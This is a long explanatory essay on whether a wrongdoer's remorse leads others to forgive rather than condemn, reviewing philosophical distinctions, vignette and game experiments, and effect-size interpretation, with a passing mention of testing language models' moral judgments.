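# Remorse after wrongdoing and its effect on forgiveness and condemnation

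## The claim about remorse and the outcomes used to test it

Remorse is distress over an act that one recognises as wrong and as one's own. It is related to guilt, shame and regret but distinct from each. Wrongdoers show it to the people they have hurt, to juries and judges, and to onlookers, and many people believe that it softens the response. Philosophers have argued about forgiveness for decades, but psychologists took it up later. *Forgiveness and Justice* (Exline, Worthington and colleagues, 2003) found few studies from before 1990 and linked the later growth to a research initiative sponsored by the John Templeton Foundation in 1997. *The Road to Forgiveness* (Fehr, Gelfand and Nag, 2010) pooled 175 studies with 26,006 participants.

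In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) write that remorse "signals acknowledgment of wrongdoing, often eliciting forgiveness rather than condemnation". They cite *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* (Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek, 2007), a review of research on shame, guilt and other moral emotions. For the claim to hold, an observer must take the wrongdoer's distress as a sign that they accept that they did the act, that it was wrong, and that they are answerable for it. This must then lead the observer to forgive rather than condemn.

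A victim can forgive someone and still condemn them in some ways, because condemning can mean judging the act wrong, blaming the person, thinking ill of their character or wanting them punished. The words "rather than" in the claim imply that more forgiveness means less condemnation. Much of the difficulty in testing the claim comes from this mismatch.

Language models are AI systems that learn from text and can give moral judgements in words or numbers. The claim now matters for them because people increasingly use them in settings that call for judgement. A model that has learned from human writing to link remorse with leniency could pass that link on to everyone who asks, whether or not the link is sound.

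### Five responses to one wrong

Suppose you spend a month on an analysis, and a colleague presents it to the department as their own. The next day you confront them and they admit it. In one version of the story they are plainly distressed at what they did, and in the other they seem untroubled, but everything else is the same. Whether the remorse makes a difference depends on which of at least five questions you are answering.

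| Response | Question about the colleague | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | How wrong was it to present your work as their own? | The act |
| Blame | How much blame do they deserve for what happened? | The person's part in the act and its results |
| Character | What kind of person are they? | The person, beyond this one act |
| Forgiveness | Have you given up your resentment, while still regarding the act as wrong? | The victim's stance towards the person |
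| Punishment | What penalty, if any, should follow? | What happens to the person next |

According to Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, judgements of wrongness are normally about intentional acts. Blame is directed at a person and draws on more information: whether they caused the outcome, whether they meant to, what their reasons were, and whether they could have prevented it. Ordinary speech reflects this difference. People ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but a search for "How wrong was what happened" in a billion-word collection of American English found no examples. People judge character by inferring from the act what kind of person would do it. Punishment is even further from a judgement of wrongness, and Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, list moral sanctions separately from moral judgements.

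People's judgments of wrongness, blame and character can differ for the same act. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that Cushman published in 2008, in which participants rated an act's wrongness mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, while their ratings of blame and punishment depended much more on the harm that followed. So if you lose a promotion because of the stolen analysis, people will probably blame the colleague more than if nobody in the room was listening, but call the act about equally wrong. People can also judge someone's character differently from the act. Tannenbaum and colleagues found in 2011 that people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table bearing the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they judged neither request wrong.

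Remorse can therefore change some of your judgments of a remorseful colleague and not others. You might find the act exactly as wrong as before, blame them just as much, think a little better of them, forgive them completely, and still want them off the project. *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments* reports a similar split in an experiment on shame and sadness rather than remorse. Observers credited wrongdoers who showed either emotion with more moral sense than those who looked neutral, and were more willing to cooperate with them, but were no less inclined to punish them.

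Not every study finds such clear differences between judgements. Malle describes work by O'Hara and colleagues in which ratings were similar whether the question said wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and a later study with a similar result. He suspects that the format was responsible, because participants rated everything on scales and always after the act, which may have led them to interpret different questions in the same way. People may also form a general impression of the wrongdoer that influences every answer. If so, a small drop in rated wrongness after remorse could mean only that people like the person more. A study that asks a single question cannot show whether this has happened, and according to *Moral judgment as information processing*, existing models of moral judgement mostly examine one type of judgement each.

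### Forgiving, excusing, condoning and reconciling

Forgiveness needs the most care of the five responses because several other ways of getting past a wrong look like it from the outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* entry distinguishes them largely by what the victim ends up believing.

Suppose you learn that the department was about to cancel the project, that nobody could reach you, and that the colleague could save the project only by presenting your analysis under their own name. You may now think the act was justified, in which case there is nothing to forgive. Or suppose the colleague mixed up two files and, without being careless, mistook your analysis for their own. Something bad still happened, but you excuse them because it was not their fault. Most philosophers hold that you cannot wholly excuse and wholly forgive a person for the same thing.

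Condoning an act can mean wrongly believing that it was fine, as when you tell yourself that everyone here borrows slides. It can also mean putting up with an act you know was wrong, and in this sense some victims condone a wrong by forgiving it too readily. Reconciling concerns the relationship. You might go back to working with the colleague because you need the job, but still resent them. You might also forgive them and never share a file with them again. Most philosophers accept that you can forgive without reconciling, though some consider reconciliation a necessary part of forgiveness.

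On the majority view, a person who forgives still believes that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer had no good excuse, but gives up resentment or, on some accounts, vengeful treatment. Psychologists mostly agree. Exline and colleagues, for example, describe forgiveness as a conscious decision to let go of bitterness and vengeance while acknowledging how serious the wrong was.

So if remorse led you to rate the theft of your work as less wrong, that would not be evidence that you had forgiven it. It would look more like you had justified or excused it. But the colleague's distress on Tuesday did not give them a better reason for the theft on Monday, or less control over it. The distress might reveal something about Monday, such as that they had acted in a panic, but then the excuse would be the panic rather than the distress.

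Philosophers disagree about what forgiving a wrongdoer implies for judging their character and for punishing them. Jean Hampton thought that a forgiver comes to see the wrongdoer as a decent person. Critics reply that one can forgive someone and still judge them a bad person to be kept at a distance. Some philosophers say that a victim who goes on punishing has not forgiven. Many others say that forgiving and punishing are compatible, so a victim can forgive a dangerous person without leaving others unprotected. If an experiment found that remorse raised forgiveness but left punishment unchanged, the result would be puzzling on the first of these views about punishment but not on the second.

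Your manager can judge the act wrong, blame the colleague and punish them, but many philosophers deny that the manager can forgive the colleague, because the wrong was not done to the manager. Some make an exception for third parties (people who judge a wrong without being its victim) if they have a close enough tie to the victim. Most people who read about a wrong in an experiment are third parties, so they have to imagine being the victim when a researcher asks them about forgiveness.

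Ordinary people do not keep to the philosophers' definition either. Exline and colleagues report a telephone survey of 1,002 American adults in which 60 per cent called it very or somewhat accurate that if you really forgive someone, you would want them released from the consequences of their actions. Seventy-three per cent said the same of the statement that you should rebuild the relationship, and 66 per cent of the statement that you should be able to forget what they did. A participant who ticks "I would forgive" may therefore mean that they would withdraw the complaint, or have lunch with the colleague again, so researchers who want to know about resentment have to ask about it directly.

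### How researchers test the claim

The most common method is the vignette experiment, in which people judge short written cases that differ in one detail. To test remorse, researchers might have half the participants read about the distressed colleague and half about the untroubled one. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce comes from the difference in the text. The versions must therefore differ only in the colleague's distress. If the remorseful colleague confesses and the other denies everything, researchers cannot separate the effect of distress from the effect of confessing.

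*The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* (Wheat and Goodwin, 2025) did not vary remorse, but its questions are a good model for studies that do. Each of 238 students read 15 vignettes from a set of 20 that ranged from taking someone's umbrella by accident to murder. On one page they said how severely the person should be punished, and on the next they rated, from 0 to 6, how wrong the actions were, how blameworthy the person was and how immoral the person was. The answers overlapped but were not interchangeable. With judgements of evil held constant, one extra point of wrongness went with 0.27 of a point more punishment, but wrongness did not reliably predict support for the death penalty. Judgements of the person predicted that support better than judgements of the act did, which asking only about wrongness would not have shown.

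One weakness of vignettes, as Kupfer and colleagues point out, is that the cases are simple and easy to interpret, whereas real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, especially in the timing and expression that hint at what a person was thinking. A vignette can state that a colleague feels remorse, but in real life you would have to infer it from their face. Participants who see several versions of a vignette can also guess what the researcher is testing, which is one reason the follow-up to the shame experiment showed each participant only one condition.

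In games with real stakes, participants impose actual penalties instead of imagined ones. The measures of punishment Malle lists include assigning another player "points of disapproval" and cutting another player's payoff. In a typical game, one player treats another unfairly and perhaps sends a message of remorse, and then the victim or an onlooker decides how much money to take from the offender. This shows what people do, sometimes at a cost to themselves, but much less about why they do it. A player who takes nothing may have forgiven the offender, may not care, or may want to keep their own money.

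In studies of recalled offences, people describe a real wrong done to them and report whether the offender showed remorse and how far they have forgiven. Because the respondents are victims of wrongs that matter to them, they can forgive in the proper sense. But remorse is not randomly assigned in these studies. Exline and colleagues report that victims forgive more readily when the offence was mild and when they were close to the offender beforehand. If close friends are also quicker to show remorse, remorse and forgiveness will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Victims who have already forgiven may also remember more remorse than there was. Following victims over time helps with this memory problem. McCullough, Fincham and Tsang did so for several weeks after an offence and found that the wish for revenge and the wish to avoid the offender gradually faded, while goodwill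 towards the offender did not, on average, grow.

### Reading the effect sizes

Studies of recalled offences usually report a correlation, r, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line. An r of 0.3 between remorse and forgiveness would mean that, of the victims who saw more remorse than the median, about 60 per cent also forgave more than the median, where 50 per cent would do so by chance. At 0.5 the share is about 67 per cent. (Both figures assume bell-shaped scores.)

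Experiments more often report the standardised difference, d:

d = (average with remorse − average without remorse) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If readers of the remorseful version average 4.5 out of 7 on forgiveness, readers of the other version average 3.75, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.5. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen reader of the remorseful version would be more forgiving than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 64 per cent of the time. When the two groups are the same size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24, so values of d and r are not directly comparable.

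Researchers also study how remorse works, and often report that one variable acts through another. Exline and colleagues give the example of apology, which may express remorse. Victims who receive an apology tend to feel more empathy for the offender, and those who feel more empathy tend to forgive more. Empathy accounted for part of the link between apology and forgiveness in a 1997 study by McCullough and colleagues, and for all of it in a 1998 study.

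Suppose that remorse raises forgiveness by 0.8 points in total. Suppose it also raises empathy by 1 point, and that among people who saw the same amount of remorse, each additional point of empathy goes with 0.5 points more forgiveness. The indirect effect, through empathy, is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. The direct effect, meaning whatever does not pass through empathy, is the remaining 0.3 points.

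An analysis of whether empathy explains remorse's effect on forgiveness is weaker evidence than the experiment it belongs to. Even when participants are randomly assigned to read about remorse, their empathy is not randomly assigned, and people who have already forgiven the wrongdoer may feel empathy as a result. Malle makes a similar complaint about studies of blame, whose results often fit several competing explanations unless researchers measure people's inferences painstakingly.

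## What remorse is and what it acknowledges

A colleague who has presented your analysis as their own can feel bad about it without admitting anything, perhaps because they fear for their job or are embarrassed that you raised it in a crowded corridor. If remorse signals that a wrongdoer acknowledges the wrong, it must include that acknowledgement, and fear and embarrassment must lack at least some of it.

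Remorse is distress over a wrong that one recognises as one's own. *Remorse and Retribution* (Maslen, 2011), a doctoral thesis on whether remorse should reduce criminal sentences, gives a fuller account. A remorseful person believes that they did something morally wrong and accepts the blame for it. They have in mind both the person they wronged and themselves as the wrongdoer. They want to atone, usually by apologising and repairing the harm, and they intend not to do it again. Most writers describe the feeling as intensely painful, which fits the word's origin in the Latin *mordere*, to bite, but the philosopher Robert Roberts thinks it can also be a brief, weak urge to atone.

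### The parts of acknowledgement

In *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?*, Pugh and Maslen (2015) separate the beliefs involved in remorse from its feelings and motives. Combining this distinction with Maslen's list gives five statements that a fully remorseful colleague could sincerely make to you: I did it, it was wrong, I am answerable for it, you were wronged, and I would not do it again.

Even the acknowledgement "I did it" can be hard to make, as in a real case that Pugh and Maslen describe. Maciej Zientarski crashed while driving at over 140 kilometres an hour. His passenger died, and he came out of a coma with no memory of the crash. A court found him guilty of causing death by dangerous driving, but he said he could not feel remorse for something he could not remember. Witnesses could convince him that he had been driving, but they were less able to tell him what he had intended, which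 he might need to know to believe that he was to blame.

People can admit that an act was wrong and still deny that they are answerable for it, because they may have an excuse. For example, a colleague who took someone's analysis can agree that doing so is wrong but insist that the manager forced them to do it.

The philosopher Raimond Gaita puts the acknowledgement "you were wronged" at the centre of remorse. On his account, a remorseful murderer is haunted by the particular person they killed, and hardly at all by the moral law they broke. Pugh and Maslen also hold that remorse needs a victim. John Deigh's account is wider and covers the destruction of anything valuable, so a walker who stamps on the last flower of a species could feel remorse. The disagreement matters little for forgiveness, since nobody is in a position to forgive the walker on the flower's behalf. But the colleague could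 admit breaking the department's rules on authorship without admitting that they wronged you.

"I would not do it again" expresses an intention rather than a prediction. Pugh and Maslen imagine an offender who sincerely means never to reoffend but later gives in to a compulsive desire they wish they did not have. The relapse casts doubt on the earlier remorse but does not prove it was false.

A person can acknowledge a wrong while hardly thinking about the victim or the future, so full remorse involves more than acknowledgement.

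### Guilt, shame, regret and embarrassment

The table shows which of these beliefs and intentions each feeling involves.

| | Remorse | Guilt | Shame | Regret | Embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I did it | Required | Usual | Not required | Not required | Usual |
| It was wrong | Required | Usual | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| I am answerable for it | Required | Usual | Not required | Not required | Not required |
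| You were wronged | Required on most accounts | Common | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| I would not do it again | Required on Maslen's account | Common | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Regret is the least demanding. The colleague regrets the theft if they wish things had gone differently, and they may wish only that they had picked an analysis you were less likely to recognise.

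Embarrassment needs an audience, real or imagined. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, it also tends to be weaker and briefer than guilt, and the embarrassed person takes less responsibility for what happened. A colleague who is only embarrassed may feel fine once everyone else has left.

A person can feel intense shame without thinking about the victim. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2018) gives the example of a soldier who tries to flee a battle. The soldier feels ashamed if they are thinking about how far they fall short of the brave soldier they wanted to be, and guilty if they are thinking about a harmful act they were responsible for. People can also be ashamed of things that are nobody's fault, such as their looks. A colleague who has wronged you and tells you in tears that they are a fraud and a failure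 may be thinking only about themselves.

Guilt is the emotion closest to remorse, and Maslen concedes that the choice between the two words is sometimes a matter of linguistic preference. But people also feel guilty about breaking a diet, which wrongs nobody, and survivors of disasters often feel guilty even though they call the feeling illogical. Some psychologists conclude that guilt does not require a belief in one's own responsibility. Miceli and Castelfranchi reply that survivors usually do hold themselves responsible for something, such as having been glad to be alive when others had died. Remorse is stricter than guilt in that it requires at least a sense of having done wrong, though Maslen allows that it can begin before someone can say what was wrong with the act.

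These boundaries partly reflect the English language. Maslen cites a survey of research in which anthropologists reported no word for guilt in Tahitian or Samoan. Indonesian does not separate shame from embarrassment, but it has different words for the feeling caused by one's own deeds (*malu*) and by someone else's (*dipermalukan*). A researcher who asks people to rate "remorse" and "guilt" separately relies on a distinction that many respondents may not make.

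### Whether guilt repairs and shame hides

The best-known psychological account distinguishes guilt from shame differently. Tangney, Youman and Stuewig, in *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt*, follow Helen Block Lewis, who proposed in 1971 that guilt is a negative judgement of something one did and shame a negative judgement of one's whole self. Suppose two people each hurt a friend's feelings with a remark. The one prone to guilt keeps thinking about the remark and wants to apologise, while the one prone to shame decides that they are a bad friend and avoids the person they hurt. On this view remorse belongs with guilt, because it includes a wish to atone, and an ashamed wrongdoer is likely to be avoiding the victim when the victim is deciding whether to forgive.

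Tangney and colleagues looked at the evidence and rejected the older views that shame and guilt arise from different kinds of events and that shame is the more public feeling. Almost no kind of event reliably produces only one of the two, and people who described their own experiences had felt shame when alone at least as often as guilt.

Much of the research on guilt and repair uses the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA), which Tangney helped to develop. In one item, you make a mistake at work and find that a co-worker is being blamed for it. You rate how likely you would be to keep quiet and avoid the co-worker, which counts towards shame, and how likely you would be to feel unhappy and eager to correct the situation, which counts towards guilt. Because the test already counts wanting to repair as guilt, a finding that guilt goes with repair partly reflects how the test was designed.

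Montes Sánchez (2014), in *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, also makes this objection and adds that TOSCA measures how prone people are to each emotion across many situations, which reveals little about how a single episode of shame affects someone. Miceli and Castelfranchi also cite studies in which TOSCA guilt scores had little or no relation to guilty feelings. Tangney and colleagues themselves acknowledge that TOSCA uses everyday mishaps that most people can imagine, so it leaves out serious events such as hitting a child with a car.

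Tracy and Robins avoided this circularity with work that did not depend on those answers. They found that guilt went with blaming something changeable and controllable, such as one's behaviour, and shame with blaming something fixed. This supports the view that guilty and ashamed people think about different things, but it is less certain that they act differently. Miceli and Castelfranchi review experiments in which ashamed people tried to restore their self-image, for instance by learning new skills, and withdrew when that seemed too difficult. Guilt can lead to self-punishment, which does nothing for the victim. People can also feel guilty about being selfish in general, or ashamed of one particular defect.

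Both descriptions are still in use. *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects* contrasts shame and guilt in its title, whereas *When style meets strategy*, published in 2026, describes newer approaches that treat the two as overlapping and dependent on context. If these approaches are right, a colleague who avoids you for a week might be ashamed, remorseful or both.

Saim and Jiang support the claim about how other people respond to remorse, including by forgiving, with a 2007 review by Tangney and colleagues that belongs to this line of research. According to its abstract, the review covers shame, guilt and embarrassment, including how shame and guilt differ and the advantages and disadvantages of each. It also covers shame about the body, ways of coping with shame, the psychobiology of shame, its link with childhood abuse, and the shame or guilt that people feel over what others have done, as well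 as elevation, gratitude, pride and empathy. The abstract describes moral emotions and their effects on the people who feel them, and it mentions neither remorse nor forgiveness. The review is an obvious source for the difference between guilt and shame, but the direct evidence on how other people respond to remorse comes from studies of victims and observers.

### Hard cases

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, explains that we would expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach even if he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, which is distress at the bad results of an act for which one is causally but not morally responsible. A passenger might be just as horrified, but could not feel agent-regret because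 they were not driving.

The driver can truthfully say "I did it", but not that he acted wrongly. However much he suffers, then, he is not acknowledging a wrong, and on the usual view of forgiveness the child's parents have nothing to forgive him for. Most philosophers also deny that he ought to feel guilty, though Gabriele Taylor disagrees. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses how other people should respond to such a driver without blaming him, drawing on tort law and restorative justice. If he had been reading a text message when the child ran out, the same tears could express remorse, and someone who saw only the tears would not know whether they did.

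A colleague who is sorry only to have been caught regrets the discovery and probably fears the consequences. They admitted the act because they had no choice, and they may not think it was wrong. One way to tell is to ask whether they would feel the same if you had never found out, but only they can know, and they can hide the answer by pretending convincingly. Remorse that begins with being caught may still be real, because some people do not think seriously about the person they have wronged until that person is standing in front of them.

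Someone who feels awful and would do it again could be in one of several positions. They might expect to relapse while sincerely intending not to, like Pugh and Maslen's compulsive offender, which is compatible with remorse. They might think that taking your analysis was the only way to save the project, in which case they are sorry about how it affected you but do not believe they acted wrongly. Or they might accept that it was wrong, feel bad, and have no plan to stop. The short definition of remorse would include this last person, but Maslen's would not, because she treats the intention not to do it again as essential. Gaita similarly says that people who weep over what they did but are never prepared to make amends have a "desperately thin moral understanding".

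Suppose the colleague apologises in a level voice, admits everything and feels nothing. They seem to have acknowledged the wrong without remorse. Pugh and Maslen suggest that, on one plausible interpretation, a person who feels nothing does not truly believe that they wronged anyone. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people can be exhausted or slow to feel things. But it may explain why a flat apology is unconvincing. Such apologies could also help test whether remorse makes people forgive only because it shows acknowledgement. If so, a full and believable admission without distress should work about as well. If it works less well, the distress must be adding something.

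The opposite case is a colleague who feels every part of remorse but never mentions it. You cannot respond to remorse you do not know about, so the claim about forgiveness has to be about remorse that other people can see, hear about or infer.

### Remorse during the act and before a repeat

Remorse is about something already done, so some descriptions of it are hard to interpret. One of the sentences that Saim and Jiang gave to language models begins "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder". The buyer has not finished buying the puppy and could still leave.

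A reader might take the sentence to mean that the buyer is reluctant. Tangney and colleagues distinguish the guilt people feel after acting from the guilt they anticipate while still choosing, and "remorse" could be a loose word for anticipated guilt. Reluctance may then suggest that the buyer has an unstated reason for the purchase, such as a child with allergies. But a reader could also conclude that the buyer knows the purchase is wrong and is going ahead anyway, which removes the excuse of ignorance and makes the buyer look worse. The sentence fits both readings, and neither is a clear case of remorse, because the buyer has not given up the act.

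Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, studied a related case in which someone does wrong, expresses guilt or shame, and then does the same thing again. In the first experiment, 242 online participants read about a company chairman who approves a project that will increase profits and harm the environment. Depending on the version, the chairman said he felt guilty, said he felt ashamed, or expressed no emotion. For some participants the story ended there, and for the others he made a similar decision two weeks later. Participants then rated how hypocritical he was, from 1 to 7.

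A second experiment, with 250 people, avoided the words "guilty" and "ashamed". The guilty chairman said that he felt bad, wanted to apologise and would like to help make things right. The ashamed chairman said that he felt bad, thought he was a terrible person and wanted to hide. These are the average hypocrisy ratings when he repeated the decision:

| What the chairman expressed | First experiment | Second experiment |
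|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 6.65 | 6.45 |
| Shame | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| No emotion | 3.56 | 3.89 |

Expressing either emotion and then repeating the act raised hypocrisy ratings by more than two points compared with expressing nothing. When the chairman did not repeat the decision, the ratings averaged 4.97 in the first experiment and 4.53 in the second, and did not differ reliably between the emotions. In the first experiment, repeating the decision also lowered how guilty people thought he had felt. They rated the guilt of the chairman who said he felt guilty at 5.03 out of 7 if the story stopped there and at 1.75 if he did it again, although a person can feel guilty and still relapse.

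Choi also concludes that people expect more change from someone who expresses guilt than shame, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the first experiment, the emotion the chairman expressed made no reliable difference to how motivated participants thought he was to change his attitude. In the second, among participants who did not read that he repeated the wrongdoing, 80.5 per cent expected him to reject similar proposals in future when he expressed shame, compared with 61.9 per cent when he expressed guilt and 27.5 per cent when he expressed no emotion. The difference between shame and guilt was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to Choi's conclusion.

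The comparison of hypocrisy ratings also has a problem. For the first experiment, Choi reports a confidence interval of 1.13 to 2.47 points for the difference between guilt and shame, but the averages are only 0.44 points apart. The interval fits a comparison between guilt and the average of the other two conditions. For guilt against shame alone, the published averages and standard deviations imply a t statistic of about 2.2 in the first experiment, just above the usual significance threshold of roughly 2, and about 1.6 in the second, which is below it.

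The wording may also partly explain the size of the hypocrisy effect in the second experiment. The guilty chairman expressed distress and also said he wanted to apologise and help put things right. Participants may have objected to the broken offer as much as to the mismatch between what he felt and what he did.

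## What a display of remorse tells other people

In Choi's first experiment, participants largely stopped believing in the chairman's guilty feelings once he repeated the decision, as though those feelings had been evidence about what he would do next. You could likewise take your colleague's distress over the stolen analysis as evidence of what they will do next, what kind of person they are, how much they value working with you, or whether they accept that they have to answer for what they did. Researchers have based an explanation of remorse's effect on each of these inferences, and the explanations differ on when remorse should have no effect.

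### Four explanations

Confessing often improves the impression people make, even though accepting responsibility for a wrong ought to bring them more blame. Gold and Weiner (2000), in *Remorse, confession, group identity, and expectancies about repeating a transgression*, explain this with attribution theory, which concerns how people work out the causes of behaviour. If a colleague stole your analysis because they are dishonest, the cause is stable and they will probably steal again. If they panicked over a deadline, they may not. Remorse makes the temporary cause more believable. In three studies that looked at remorse alongside the harm done, its personal relevance and the group status of those involved, remorse had the largest overall effect on the measures of forgiveness. It most changed how stable people judged the cause to be, and that judgement strongly influenced whether they expected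 further wrongs. If this explanation is right, remorse should have little effect when you already know whether the colleague will do it again.

Affect control theory, a mathematical theory of emotion from sociology, explains remorse by how well an emotion fits a person and an act. People share feelings about roles and actions, for example that a teacher is good and that cheating is bad. When someone you regard as decent does something bad, you expect them to feel terrible. If they do, you can still regard them as decent, but if they look untroubled, the easiest explanation is that they never were decent. Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Tsoudis (1994), in *Heinous crime or unfortunate accident?*, used simulations based on the theory to predict how people would respond to confessions. They then gave students written confessions by drivers responsible for vehicular manslaughter, who either appeared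 remorseful or did not. As predicted, remorse indirectly affected the sentences students recommended, through their view of what kind of person the driver was.

In a review of how defendants' emotions affect legal decisions, Heath (2009) mentions that a remorseful defendant may seem less deviant or less likely to reoffend. These impressions are hard to separate in practice, because people expect decent people to behave better in future. But affect control theory implies that remorse should improve people's opinion of an offender even if the offender could never wrong anyone again.

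A third possibility is that remorse shows you that the colleague still values you, which makes them worth more to you. Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) argue in *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* that a victim has to weigh the risk of further harm against the benefits of future cooperation. Avoiding the offender prevents more harm but may cut the victim off from shared friends. Revenge may deter the offender or start a cycle of retaliation. Forster and colleagues argue that natural selection would have favoured minds that keep a running estimate of each relationship's value. A betrayal lowers the estimate and an apology raises it again. If so, remorse should matter most between people who expect to deal with each other in future.

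In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, the philosophers Dill and Darwall argue that people who condemn a wrongdoer want that person to hold themselves accountable. People who condemn want more than money or reputation, since they pay to punish cheats in anonymous games even when they will never meet them again. They also don't seem to be aiming at deterrence, because the punishments people recommend hardly change when researchers vary how well a punishment would deter others. Being accountable in this way always means that wrongdoers accept they did wrong, feel guilty about it and take on the standard they broke. It often also means confessing, making amends and accepting punishment. A remorseful wrongdoer has therefore already done much of what the people condemning them want.

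The main rival to this theory is retribution, the view that people want the wrongdoer to suffer in proportion to their blame. To decide between the two, Dill and Darwall use experiments in which people punished someone who had treated them unfairly. In one, by Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, some participants then received a message in which the offender said he understood that he deserved the punishment. These participants felt more satisfied than those who received no such message. People who punished without receiving the message were no more satisfied than people who had not punished, which is hard to explain if they wanted only to make the offender suffer.

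But the message came after the punishment, so the experiment shows that acknowledgement makes punishing more satisfying, not that it makes people want to punish less. Participants also read an apology and an offer of compensation into the message, so something other than remorse may have satisfied them. Dill and Darwall claim that forgiveness occurs "when and only when" the offender adequately shows remorse. The meta-analysis they cite, by Fehr and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.42 between apology and forgiveness, which is far too weak to support a rule with no exceptions.

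A single apology usually gives evidence for all four explanations. Their implications differ in less common cases, such as those below. Each entry shows what an explanation implies about whether you should soften.

| What you know about the colleague | Attribution | Affect control | Relationship value | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful, but retires tomorrow and will never see you again | Little | Yes | Little | Yes |
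| Remorseful, but has a compulsion and will probably do it again | Little | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| Eager to keep working with you, but denies having done wrong | Little | Little | Yes | No |

### An experiment on relationship value

Relationship value, like empathy, may be a result of forgiveness rather than a cause of it. Forster and colleagues tried to address this problem by randomly varying both how much the victim valued the offender and whether the offender apologised.

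The researchers recruited 971 American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker first chatted online with another real participant for nine and a half minutes, using prompts that encouraged them to share personal information. Everything after that was staged. Participants believed they were in a group of four. They spent five minutes writing about a social issue that mattered to them and then read the group's comments on their essay. One comment was insulting and included the hope that the participant "learns a thing or two". For some participants the insult appeared to come from the person they had chatted with, and for the rest it appeared to come from a stranger. As intended, participants said they liked and felt close to their chat partners far more than they did the other group members.

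The insulter then sent the participant a message. In the apology condition, the insulter wrote that they were really sorry for being mean and wanted to share some of their bonus, then sent a dollar. In the other condition, the message was small talk about the task. Participants then rated the insulter's relationship value, for example by saying whether this person could become important in their life. They also answered 17 questions about forgiveness, covering goodwill, avoidance and revenge.

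| Who wrote the insult | Effect of apology on forgiveness (b) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.198 | 0.135 to 0.260 |
| A stranger (low value) | 0.277 | 0.189 to 0.364 |
| The chat partner (high value) | 0.123 | 0.035 to 0.211 |

Apologising raised forgiveness whether a stranger or a chat partner had written the insult, but the effect was more than twice as large for strangers, a statistically significant difference. Overall, forgiveness was about 0.40 higher with an apology than without one, measured in units of a statistical forgiveness score rather than points on a questionnaire. This gap is twice the coefficient b because the researchers coded an apology as +1 and no apology as −1.

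Forster and colleagues take this difference as direct evidence for their explanation. If an apology works by making the victim value the offender more, it should add less when the victim already values the offender highly. Their measurements fit this explanation. Before any apology, participants still valued a chat partner who had insulted them more than a stranger who had done so, and the apology then increased how much they valued the stranger by a larger amount.

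But other explanations would also account for the difference. Participants forgave chat partners more to begin with, so an apology had less resentment to remove, regardless of how apologies work. The researchers also had not predicted the direction of the difference, so a larger effect for chat partners would have counted as support too, which makes the test easier to pass.

The statistical analysis of relationship value has a different weakness. Apology had an indirect effect on forgiveness, through relationship value, of 0.285 and a direct effect of −0.087, for a total of 0.198. Taken literally, relationship value explains more than the whole effect, and among people who valued the insulter equally, those who received an apology forgave slightly less. The overlap between the relationship value and forgiveness questionnaires may have inflated the indirect effect. Someone who agrees that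 the insulter could become important in their life has nearly agreed that they would act warmly towards them, which is one of the forgiveness questions.

Apologies also changed how likely participants thought the insulter was to take advantage of them, while the friendly chat did not. This effect, which closeness did not produce, is similar to what Gold and Weiner propose.

The apology came with a dollar, so nobody in the experiment saw remorse on its own, and a person who hands over money may seem more valuable whether or not they are sorry. Nearly half the participants (467) were suspicious of the set-up, although their results did not differ reliably from everyone else's. Participants also had only nine minutes of chat in which to form a relationship. Forster and colleagues point to earlier survey research in which apologies worked better between partners with a long history. In studies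 of how people respond to prejudice, Szanton et al. (2025) likewise found that attempts to put things right were better received in close relationships. The experiment is good evidence that an apology with a payment makes people more forgiving of someone they have just met, but weaker evidence that relationship value is the reason.

### How much a display should change your mind

All four explanations treat remorse as evidence of something you cannot see directly. The strength of that evidence depends on who else would have shown remorse. Suppose you want to know whether the colleague has reformed, meaning that they would not steal your work again, and you think the chances are even before you see their reaction. The numbers that follow are invented.

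Imagine 1,000 colleagues in this position, 500 of whom have reformed. Remorse is visible in 80 per cent of the reformed colleagues, or 400 people, and in 40 per cent of the others, or 200 people. If your colleague shows remorse, they are one of these 600, and the chance that they have reformed is

400 ÷ (400 + 200) ≈ 67%

If they show no remorse, they are one of the remaining 400, of whom only 100 have reformed, so the chance falls to 25 per cent.

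Now suppose everyone knows that the manager goes easier on people who look sorry, so 95 per cent of the reformed colleagues and 90 per cent of the others show remorse. Of the 925 people who show it, 475 have reformed, as have 25 of the 75 who do not.

| | Chance of reform before | After a display | After no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by 80% of the reformed and 40% of the rest | 50% | 67% | 25% |
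| Shown by 95% of the reformed and 90% of the rest | 50% | 51% | 33% |

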